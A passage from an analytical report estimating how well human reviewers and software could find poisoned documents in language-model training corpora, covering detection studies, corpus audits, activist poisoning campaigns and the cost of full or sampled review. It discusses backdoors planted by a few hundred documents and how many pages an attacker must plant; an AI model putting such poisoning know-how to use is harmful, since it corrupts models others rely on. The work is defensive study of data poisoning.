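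A document reviewer has an advantage over these people, because a page's claims may conflict with something the reviewer knows. Wikipedia hoaxes, articles about invented people, places or events, provide a closer test of document review. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) chose 64 hoaxes that had lasted a long time and attracted readers. They paired each one with five genuine articles of similar length, links and layout. Paid online workers saw the two articles side by side and picked the hoax, without searching the web or following links. Ten people judged each of the 320 pairs and were right 66% of the time.

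Judging a single article is harder than picking the hoax from a pair. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, 66% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a sensitivity (*d′*) of √2 × *z*(0.66), or about 0.58. A reader with that sensitivity who judged one article at a time, with no bias toward either answer, would catch about 61% of hoaxes and wrongly flag about 39% of genuine articles.

The workers relied too much on appearance. They tended to suspect shorter articles with fewer links and less of Wikipedia's usual formatting, although the hoaxes in the test were generally longer than the genuine articles. The hoaxes that fooled the most people were typically 2.7 times as long as those that fooled the fewest. Some hoaxes were obvious from their titles, and people were right 96% of the time about one called "Mama Mo Yeah". But they were right in only 31% of the pairs that included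 the short, clumsily phrased article on DXMM, a real Philippine radio station. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a later collection of hoax articles, also attributes the difficulty of spotting hoaxes to style, since they often follow Wikipedia's official guidelines.

A classifier that Kumar and colleagues built got 86% of the same pairs right. Its large advantage over the workers came from information they could not see, such as the creator's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject. When the researchers restricted it to appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%. The text of a hoax may still contain evidence, since the workers read for meaning and did better than chance. The restricted classifier did not read for meaning, and its measurements of appearance could not help because the researchers had matched the articles on appearance.

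Results for news are similar. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people to judge whether news fragments were real or fake. Participants recognised 68.1% of the fake items, but they also wrongly doubted roughly a third of the true machine-written items. Their accuracy on fake items was 71.2% over the first ten judgments and 60.9% over judgments 21 to 30. They were right 74.1% of the time when they took longer than the median of 34 seconds, and 67.3% when they took less. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the people who stayed for 30 items may differ from those who left after ten.

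Readers can do much better with some kinds of false claim. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people judging tweets scored 0.92 out of 1 on false tweets written by people and 0.89 on those written by GPT-3, an early language model. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) likewise found that people were mostly worse at spotting misinformation written by ChatGPT than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. The difference in the tweet experiment was small, so recognising a false claim probably depends more on the claim than on who wrote it.

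### Marking propaganda

A manipulative page may contain no false statements. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) looked for manipulation in the wording of 451 news articles. They hired professional annotators to mark 18 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. The researchers had first tried ordinary online workers, who rarely recognised propaganda when they agreed with it.

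Two annotators marked each article independently, then settled their differences with a third person. Before discussion, the two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 on gamma, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people mark exactly the same passages and around 0 when they match no better than chance. They disagreed mostly because one annotator had marked something the other had missed, and seldom about which technique a passage used.

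The annotators made 11,122 marks that their partner had not, and after discussion they kept 5,921 of them (53%). The finished dataset contains 7,485 marked passages. At face value, these counts imply that about four-fifths of those passages were found by only one of the two annotators, and that the average annotator working alone found at most 60%. Recognising a whole article as propaganda is easier than finding every passage, since the average article contained about 17, but a campaign page might contain only one.

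More recent projects have had similar trouble with agreement. In *ProBel* (2026), a dataset covering 23 techniques, individual annotators' agreement with the final labels was 0.535 in English and 0.546 in Arabic. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), 51 annotators in six teams labelled propaganda, and agreement, measured by kappa, was about 21 percentage points higher within teams than between them. A developer's reviewers could therefore agree with one another but still understand manipulation differently from another team.

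In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), six annotators reliably distinguished articles in propagandist outlets from articles in the regular press, although some of them had designed the experiment, which may have helped. They tended to label articles as propaganda when they also found them exaggerated or pejorative, so they were probably responding to tone and would have far fewer clues if the propaganda were written calmly.

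### Telling machine-written text from human writing

Early studies suggested that people could hardly recognise machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a machine had written online self-descriptions, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Subject expertise doesn't help much either. University lecturers in a study listed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) did only slightly better than chance on academic texts.

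In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written, as half of them were, and to explain each verdict. Four readers who did not use chatbots for writing performed close to chance, though they rated their confidence at about four out of five. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles in the same round. The majority verdict of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They had learned the words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and they noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

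The table includes only tests in which readers judged one text at a time, as a corpus reviewer would.

| Readers | Machine-written texts recognised | Human-written texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Four people who did not use chatbots for writing | 57% | about 48% |
| Five people who often used chatbots for writing | 93% | about 96% |
| University lecturers | 57% | 64% |
| Eight urologists, judging newer models | 49% | 62% |

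The frequent users' skill did not always carry over to new models. One of the five caught every article by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was prompted to sound human. The majority verdict remained accurate because the other four still recognised most of o1-pro's articles.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also tested people who knew language models well. Nineteen researchers and students averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages, but in most of the 21 tests they saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to say which was which. Only two tests used single texts, and accuracy in those was 80.0% on Russian academic summaries and 50.1% on Arabic tweets.

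Practice with feedback seems to help. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right became more accurate. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. A developer could offer this training cheaply, because it can produce any number of examples and know who or what wrote each one.

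*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested the urologists in the table on text from newer models. They read 60 abstracts of medical studies, 15 by the original researchers and 45 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and recognised only 40.0% of Claude's as machine-written. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right, and they agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance. The result doesn't show that frequent chatbot users have lost their advantage, because abstracts are short and follow a fixed pattern, and the urologists were not chosen for their experience with chatbots.

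Another paper, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), concludes flatly that people cannot tell machine-written text from human writing, but its evidence is weak. About 98% of the items were machine-written, which leaves fewer than 50 judgments of human writing. The paper also reports 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people who each judged at least five items, which would require at least 5,270 judgments. It finds that familiarity with fake news is associated with better accuracy, while the team's other paper, which used the same website, finds almost no link.

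Developers no longer need people to detect machine-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, without special training, on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents. It also flagged about 0.5% of recent news articles that a specialised detector had classed as human-written, though some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written.

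### Why machine authorship is a poor sign of poison

Even a near-perfect detector of machine writing would be a poor poison detector, because honest people now routinely publish machine-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for their detection software's errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union's site.

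Suppose that a corpus of ten billion documents is 24% machine-written and contains 250 poisoned documents, all written by machine. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 2.4 billion documents, of which one in 9.6 million would be poisoned, compared with one in 40 million in the whole corpus. Reviewers who read only the flagged documents would be about four times as likely to come across poison. Poison would still be so rare that this would hardly help. A developer could delete everything the detector flagged, but that would remove nearly a quarter of the corpus and still leave any poison that a person had written.

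Readers can also make the opposite mistake and trust a page because they think a person wrote it. People wrote the hoaxes that fooled Kumar's readers, as well as most propaganda before 2022, so whether a person wrote a page has little to do with whether it is honest.

### A page from a campaign

Suppose a web page compares dehumidifiers from two invented makers, Alder and Birch. It gives the correct capacity, noise level and price of each. It notes that Birch's is cheaper but recommends Alder's because Birch's pumps "tend to fail after a couple of winters". The page may be one person's honest opinion, or one of 250 that somebody planted to make language models prefer Alder.

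A reviewer who checks the specifications will find them correct. The pump claim is harder to check, because makers seldom publish failure rates and the writer may really have owned a faulty machine. The tone is mild, so a reviewer looking for loaded language or exaggeration would find none. The page might use card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side, but Da San Martino and colleagues left that technique off their list because annotators could not judge it without consulting other sources. Even knowing that a machine wrote the page would not show that it is dishonest, because machines also write many honest shopping guides.

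Now suppose that the corpus contains 10,000 honest pages comparing the two makers, and that 4,000 of them prefer Alder. With the 250 planted pages there are 4,250, so the chance that any one of them belongs to the campaign is 250 in 4,250, or 5.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says how much the wording should change that estimate:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this wording in a planted page ÷ chance of this wording in an honest page)

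If planted pages read just like honest ones, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the estimate stays at 5.9%. A more skilful reader or a second reader would do no better. The reviewers could flag every page that prefers Alder, losing 16 honest pages for each planted one, or flag none. Real campaign pages may contain clumsy phrases or odd details that push the fraction above 1, and readers would catch some of those, but better imitations would contain fewer of them.

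The evidence of a campaign lies in what its pages have in common. Counting opinions would reveal little, because the campaign raises the share preferring Alder only from 40% to 41.5%, and nobody knows what the honest share should be. A stronger sign would be 250 apparently unrelated sites making the same claim about Birch's pumps when owners' forums never mention it. A campaign can't easily avoid such repetition, because one page is unlikely to change a model's answers. The experiments that shifted models' company preferences used thousands of planted passages.

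A person reading random pages would almost never see two from the same campaign, so software would have to gather pages that make the same claim for a person to read together. Deduplication doesn't do this because it looks for shared wording rather than shared claims. The person would also have to rule out innocent explanations for the agreement. Shops repeat what manufacturers tell them, reviewers borrow from one another, and Birch's pumps may really be bad.

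Authorship software might sometimes detect that one person wrote pages on several supposedly independent sites, but probably only if that person had already published a lot. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone. For machine-written pages, a model with that ability could often name the company whose model produced the text, but that wouldn't identify the customer who requested it.

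### Readers with more time and sources

Most of the readers in these studies worked quickly and could not look anything up. Experts who can check sources do better, at least with outright inventions. Wikipedia's patrollers, experienced volunteers who examine new articles, can search the web, check the references and look at the creator's past edits. In a study of 21,218 hoaxes that editors had flagged and deleted, Kumar and colleagues found that 90% had been flagged within an hour of the patrol check. Editors had also wrongly flagged and later cleared 960 genuine articles, so only about 4% of their flags were mistaken.

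The 90% figure counts only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, so the true detection rate must be lower. When the researchers ran their classifier over Wikipedia's history, it flagged an article about a popcorn entrepreneur that had survived for almost seven years, and an editor confirmed it was a hoax. About one known hoax in 100 lasted more than a year. One, about a war called the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years.

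Outside sources can also mislead a careful checker. "Jar'Edo Wens", an Aboriginal god invented on Wikipedia, appeared in at least one nonfiction book before anyone exposed the hoax. A fact-checker who consulted that book would have found the false claim confirmed. A campaign that spread a false claim across many websites could similarly mislead a reviewer who checked it with a web search.

Careful reading is also slow. Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so each reader spent about four to eight minutes reading an article and writing an explanation. The near-perfect majority verdict took five readers, or 20 to 40 minutes of work per article. The propaganda annotation didn't require checking facts against outside sources, but it still took 395 hours for 451 articles. That is about 53 minutes per article, split among the two annotators and the person who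 settled their disagreements. At that rate, eight hours of paid work would cover about nine articles averaging 914 words.

More time would help most with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a war took place. It would help less with the dehumidifier page. A fact-checker might spend a day calling repair shops and find that Birch's pumps are as reliable as anyone's, but that wouldn't show the page was written to mislead, because an honest customer with one broken pump could have written the same thing.

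## What audits of real training corpora have found

Several groups have examined real training data for content that should not be there. Some read samples, and others used software to search a whole collection for something specific. None was looking for poison in general, but their results show what kinds of fault each method can find.

### One hundred lines per language

In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to audit 205 language-specific corpora from five public collections of web text that developers use to train multilingual models and translation software. For each corpus, a volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked whether each was usable, in the wrong language or not language at all. If the corpus paired sentences with translations, the volunteer also marked wrong translations.

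The sample had no correct lines in 15 of the corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. Much of the "Hawaiian" text in one collection was Twi, a language of Ghana. The volunteers read about 21,000 of 18 billion sentences, or roughly one in 870,000.

Such small samples were enough because the faults were common. If half the lines in a corpus are bad, a random 100 will usually contain between 40 and 60 bad ones, whether the corpus has ten thousand lines or ten billion. The faults were also easy to see. Volunteers who didn't speak a language used dictionaries and web searches, and in one collection they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct. A standard language-identification program did worse at part of this job, with an average precision of only 40.6% on lines that the volunteers had labelled.

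A native speaker could get through 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, or about a second per sentence. That is enough time to notice gibberish but not to check a fact.

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend looking at a sample of any dataset before using it. This helps find widespread faults, but a clean sample is weak evidence that rare ones are absent. If a sample of 100 lines contains no examples of a fault, that fault could still affect about 3% of the corpus, or 300 million documents out of ten billion.

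### Known images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion captioned images that developers have used to train image generators. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that it contained child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, the investigation found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and there were more than 1,008 actual instances.

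According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, researchers found these images mainly with tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compare a fingerprint of each image with those of abuse images already known to child-protection organisations. The researchers did not look through the dataset or view the abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

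With 3,000 such images among five billion, a person looking at random images would find one in about every 1.7 million they viewed. According to Fortune (2023), an earlier Google audit of a LAION dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Those are common enough on the web that an auditor can find them without a list of known examples.

The count is a minimum because fingerprints can't identify abuse images that nobody has reported before and because, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the team checked only a subset of the files.

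### The search for the Pravda network

The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes at least three million articles a year. Several research groups believe its main purpose is to influence language models. A "high-quality" training dataset reportedly contained more of the network's material than a "low-quality" one.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who has worked on training a multilingual language model, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for pages from 306 web domains and found nearly two million from 2024 alone. Brandizzi then searched the dataset described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC*, 6.3 trillion tokens of English text based on Common Crawl, which NVIDIA had sorted with several quality classifiers. The high-quality part contained 21,998 matching documents (30 per million), and the low-quality part contained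 6,920 (two per million). Brandizzi suggests that filters may have trouble removing subtle propaganda.

However, many of the matching pages probably have nothing to do with the network. The matches go back to 2013 and include 879,992 documents from 2020. A French government agency first exposed the network in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages. About a third of the matches are in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and Slovakia's Pravda and Ukraine's Ukrainska Pravda are established newspapers that are not part of the network. Brandizzi's search began with every address containing "pravda", so it may well have picked up their pages. In a footnote, Brandizzi estimates that only about 2.68% of the matching documents are "hardcore propaganda".

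The Nemotron figures are also hard to reconcile with an independent check. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024. Brandizzi found nearly 29,000 matching documents in a dataset that NVIDIA had built from crawls up to that year. That is almost 800 times as many, though the two counts aren't strictly comparable because DFRLab counted one site and Brandizzi used a long list of sites.

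Most likely, Brandizzi's list caught a lot of ordinary journalism. A quality filter should select edited news more often than the average web page, so the higher rate in the high-quality part may have little to do with propaganda. Someone could largely settle the question in an afternoon by reading 100 of the 21,998 documents.

The network has since become easier to find. DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 of its English articles in Common Crawl by November 2025. But a page in the archive doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It reproduced nothing from a site run by another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl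 had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Developers' filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Most Pravda articles are too recent for this test, because the model's training data ends in December 2023.

TildeOpen's developers used a blocklist to remove the Pravda network's sites, partly because EU sanctions required them to exclude certain Russian outlets. They expect some contamination to remain despite what they call "extensive manual review".

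### Propaganda from known sources and its copies

Counts are more reliable when they start from a checked list of web addresses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose addresses for state media outlets, and people verified each one. Software then searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for pages from those addresses and found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times as many as DFRLab counted for the Pravda network's English site. FineWeb can contain the same article several times, which inflates the total, but it clearly has more pages from openly published state media than from the Pravda site.

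State media from all countries, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up 0.19% to 0.6% of English pages, depending on the year, and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Someone who read 100 random pages in each language would therefore see about 18 from state outlets in Uyghur and often none in English.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched by wording, which can find text that has spread to sites missing from a list of web addresses. They compared five-word sequences in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with those in about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or had distributed through an official study app. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, were similar enough to count as matches. The share was 24% among documents that mentioned plenary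 meetings of the Communist Party, according to the project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of such domains would have missed most of them. Other outlets may quote official articles openly, so copying doesn't prove a covert campaign. Still, the text can affect a model. Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an older open model, on 6,400 scripted articles. When they asked it about China's government in Chinese, its answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about similar events had a weaker effect.

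### Working passwords in public datasets

The largest search so far looked for passwords and access keys. Truffle Security, a company that specialises in finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, the website that hosts most open AI training data. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One was a cloud access key that somebody had pasted into a chatbot. It appeared in a public collection of chatbot conversations and in about 18 copies of that collection. An earlier scan by the same company found 11,908 working credentials in Common Crawl, according to The Stack.

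The company sells a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. But its method is less prone to false alarms than most, because many credentials have a recognisable format and software can test whether one works by trying to log in. The scan could therefore find secrets that no one had listed beforehand, which fingerprint matching can't do. It also shows that even a very large corpus can be searched completely. Poison is harder to search for because poisoned documents share no standard format and no quick test can confirm one.

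### Campaigns to poison AI

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, an open attempt to damage AI models by supplying website owners with faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, writes that it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether companies can easily remove the material. In the test described earlier, a public pipeline kept nearly all the faulty code from a service of this kind, so some of it may well have reached training corpora. Nobody appears to have measured an effect on a commercial model.

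The successes campaigners can point to mostly involve web search. A Reddit group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A journalist invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters and wrote about it on a personal website, and leading chatbots repeated the story within 24 hours. The chatbots must have found the page through live search, because developers could hardly have collected it, trained new models on it and released them in a day. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents the case as poisoned training data. A company can fix an error from live search by blocking the page, without retraining the model.

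### When reading works and when searching works

These audits broadly support the idea that reviewers find common faults by reading documents and rare ones by searching for them, once they know what to look for. Detection also depends on how visible a fault is.

| Fault | How common | Visible in a single item? | How auditors found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language or other unusable text | More than half the lines in 87 corpora | Yes | People read 100 lines per corpus |
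| Chinese state-coordinated text | 1.64% of documents | Often not | Software compared wording with known articles |
| Working credentials | 221,303 in 187 million files | Yes, though not whether they work | Software searched for them and tested them |
| Child abuse images | At least 1 in 5 million | Yes | Software compared fingerprints with known images |

A reader of 100 random documents would see, on average, one or two examples of the Chinese state-coordinated text. The reader would probably not recognise them, because the best evidence of coordination is a match with another article. When Waight and colleagues showed annotators pairs of texts that software had matched, the annotators generally suspected copying.

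Searching also depends on how well the searcher can describe the target. A match on a fingerprint or a login test leaves little doubt, but searching for a word in web addresses can bring in whole newspapers by mistake. Reading a sample of the matches can reveal such mistakes, and it takes far less work than reading a sample of the corpus large enough to find the target.

Hidden poison is hard to find with either method because it is rare and nobody knows what to search for until someone finds a first example.

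### What the lack of reported cases means

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that poisoned web pages planted a backdoor in a deployed commercial model. How reassuring this is depends on how likely people would be to notice one. Suppose we estimate a 20% chance that a model was damaged by poisoning. If the damage made the model visibly worse for everyone, the chance of a public report might be 95%, and the absence of reports would lower our estimate to about 1%. If the damage were a backdoor with an obscure trigger, the chance of a report might be only 5%, and our estimate would fall only to about 19%.

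These percentages are invented, but the two cases do differ, because users who never type a backdoor's trigger will see nothing wrong. Outsiders usually can't search the training data either, because AI companies rarely release it. A company that found poisoned documents in its own corpus could delete them without telling anyone. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence that activists have not broken commercial models, but very weak evidence that no backdoors exist.

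Slanted text in training data may already have affected models. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. State media in the training data may not be the only cause, and the Chinese government may not have intended to influence the model. The researchers could find this difference by asking the same questions in both languages, without having to guess a trigger.

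## What reading a whole corpus would cost and catch

A developer could try to catch hidden poison by hiring enough people to read the entire corpus. Nobody appears to have done this, but five assumptions are enough to estimate the cost:

- A token is 0.75 words.
- A person reads 240 words a minute.
- A document has 1,000 tokens, or 750 words. Documents in the Olmo 3 pool average about 930 tokens.
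- A full-time reader works 1,800 hours a year.
- A reader earns $20 an hour. Offices, managers and training cost extra.

On these assumptions one document takes just over three minutes and costs $1.04.

| Corpus | Documents | Hours | Person-years | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 13.5 million | 7,500 | $270 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion | 780 million | 430,000 | $16 billion |

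The smaller corpus is the same size as the largest one in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues. The size of the larger corpus is a round figure for a big commercial model. The 15,000 people who reviewed posts for Facebook and Instagram in 2020 would need six months to read the smaller corpus and 29 years to read the larger one.

Reading is also far slower than training. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 billion tokens in roughly nine hours on four server nodes. Reading the same text once would take 1,500 people a year.

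The assumed reading speed is realistic for ordinary reading. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300.

Inspection may be slower. Brysbaert also describes old speed tests in which students had to find a word that didn't fit in each short passage, which is closer to what a reviewer does. Students read about 309 words a minute on easy passages, but 212 on one harder test and between 130 and 154 on another. People can scan for a particular word at perhaps 650 words a minute, but software does that better, and a reviewer looking for unknown poison doesn't know which word to scan for.

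At working moderators' pace of 200 items a day, reading the smaller corpus would take a similar amount of time, about 5,800 person-years instead of 7,500.

### How much harder review makes an attack

Suppose reviewers read everything and the developer deletes each poisoned document they recognise. If an attack needs *n* documents and the reviewers' recall is *r*, the attacker has to get *n* ÷ (1 − *r*) documents into the corpus so that *n* remain after review. Many planted documents never reach the corpus. If each has a chance *p* of reaching it, the attacker has to plant *n* ÷ (*p* × (1 − *r*)) documents.

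The table uses 250 documents for *n* and 0.13% for *p*, the estimate by Graf and colleagues.

| Recall | Times as many documents | Documents that must reach the corpus | Pages the attacker must try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 250 | 192,000 |
| 14% | 1.16 | 291 | 224,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 385,000 |
| 78% | 4.5 | 1,136 | 874,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 100 | 25,000 | 19 million |

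The people who inspected poisoned photographs caught about 90% of those with false labels but under 14% of those that had been subtly altered. At 14% recall, a $270 million review would force the attacker to add 41 documents. At 90%, the attacker would have to try 1.9 million pages, about twice the most that Graf and colleagues consider feasible. Raising recall from 90% to 99% would make the attack another ten times harder.

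Reviewers of a real corpus would probably miss a larger share of the poison than those inspectors did, because it would be rarer than the one picture in ten they saw. In Wolfe's baggage experiment, misses rose from 16% when one bag in ten contained a target to 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. If the inspectors' misses grew in the same proportion, from 10% to about 19%, the attacker would need about five times as many documents as without review, instead of ten times as many.

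The table may also understate the protection, because planting more documents gives reviewers more chances to recognise the attack. A reviewer with 14% recall who read a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would flag about 35 of them. If someone confirmed that even one was poisoned, software could find the others, provided they resembled it. But those 35 would be hard to pick out from all the other flagged documents.

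### False alarms

The same inspectors flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. At that rate, reviewers of the 260-billion-token corpus would flag about 24 million clean documents. With 90% recall, they would also flag 225 poisoned ones, so there would be roughly 100,000 false alarms for each poisoned document they caught. In the 15-trillion-token corpus, there would be about six million false alarms for each.

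For half of their flags to be right, reviewers could wrongly flag no more than one in every 1.2 million clean documents. The lowest rate of wrong flags in the inspection tests was about one in 20.

A developer could accept the false alarms and delete everything the reviewers flag. That would remove 9% of the text, which makes sense if recall is 90%. If recall is 14%, deleting the flagged documents is hardly better than deleting the same amount of text at random.

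The alternative is to have a second person check the 24 million flagged documents. This would cost only about $25 million, but the second person would make mistakes too. Suppose each document goes through a chain of readers who have the same error rates and make unrelated mistakes, and it stays flagged only if every reader flags it. After five readers, about 1,650 clean documents and 148 poisoned ones would remain, so one in 12 of the remaining flags would be right. The readers would also have missed 102 poisoned documents, about as many as the 100 that were too few to produce gibberish.

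In practice the chain would leave many more false alarms, because readers tend to make mistakes on the same pages. A harmless but badly translated page, for example, is likely to look odd to everyone who reads it.

### Adding a second reader

A developer that wants to miss fewer documents can have two people read each one and act if either flags it. This doubles the cost, and how much it helps depends on how often both people miss the same documents.

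If each reader misses 10% of the poison and their misses are independent, the attacker needs 100 times as many documents. If their misses partly overlap, let *b* be the share of poisoned documents that no reader would recognise and *q* the chance that one reader overlooks any of the others. Then *k* readers together miss

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*ᵏ.

Suppose half of that 10% is a shared blind spot, so *b* is 5%. Two readers then miss 5.3%, and the attacker needs 19 times as many documents. Adding more readers can't raise that multiple above 20.

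Medical researchers reviewing the evidence on a treatment screen thousands of abstracts for relevant studies, and they have measured how much a second reader helps. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, one reader missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and two readers missed 2.5%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. If the readers' misses were independent, two readers would have missed 1.8%. The difference between 2.5% and 1.8% is within the trial's margin of error, so most of the misses were probably lapses that a second person could catch.

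Those readers worked from written criteria for what counted as relevant, but results still vary a great deal from one project to another. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review in which single readers missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0% to 58%).

A second reader would probably help less with subtle poison, since *Errors in visual search* reports that people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets each time.

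Adding readers would be a poor way to catch subtle poison, even if their misses were independent. If each reader catches 14% of poisoned documents, it takes seven readers per document to catch more than 60%, which would cost $1.9 billion for the smaller corpus. Together, the seven would flag 65% of the poisoned documents but also 49% of the clean ones.

Giving readers different jobs might work better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. One reader could look for stray characters and unexplained codes while another checked factual claims. Fact-checking would take much longer than the three minutes assumed here.

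### Reading a random sample

A developer might settle for finding out whether the corpus contains poison. Reading a random sample can do that more cheaply.

If *n* of the *D* documents in a corpus are poisoned, a random sample of *s* documents contains at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − e^(−*sn*/*D*). For this to be 95%, *sn*/*D* has to be about 3, which gives

*s* ≈ 3*D* ÷ *n*.

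If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, the sample has to contain about 3.1 million documents. Reading it would take 90 person-years and cost $3.3 million. A sample of 10,000 documents, already a large job for a small team, would have a 1% chance of containing a poisoned document.

For a given number of poisoned documents, the required sample grows in proportion to the corpus. With 250 poisoned documents, it is always 1.2% of all documents, which in the 15-trillion-token corpus means reading 180 million documents for about $190 million. The attacker's task doesn't grow in the same way, because 250 documents were enough at every size Souly and colleagues tested. If attackers instead had to poison 0.1% of all documents, a sample of 3,000 would be enough for a corpus of any size and would cost about $3,000.

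These figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only a fraction *r*, the sample has to be 1 ÷ *r* times as large. For subtle poison, at 14% recall, they would have to read 22 million documents from the smaller corpus, at a cost of $23 million. They would also raise false alarms at the same rate as in a complete reading. The sample of 3.1 million would produce about 285,000 false alarms and contain three poisoned documents on average.

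A lead can greatly reduce the reading needed to find a rare document. Zhang and colleagues already knew of 36 pages from a crawler trap in the crawls underlying two rounds of FineWeb. They scanned the two rounds by computer, more than 443 million documents in all, and found one such page. A person reading at random would have had to read about 420 million documents for a 95% chance of finding it.

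### Letting software choose what people read

The most thorough evidence on triage, where people read only what software ranks as most suspicious, comes from research on hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022 and sampled 540,000 original tweets in eight languages and from four countries. Three native speakers labelled each sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

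On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, about 80% of these were still online, and Twitter had been only slightly more likely to remove them than other tweets. Tonneau and colleagues wanted to know whether this was because nobody could find the hateful tweets or because Twitter had too few people looking.

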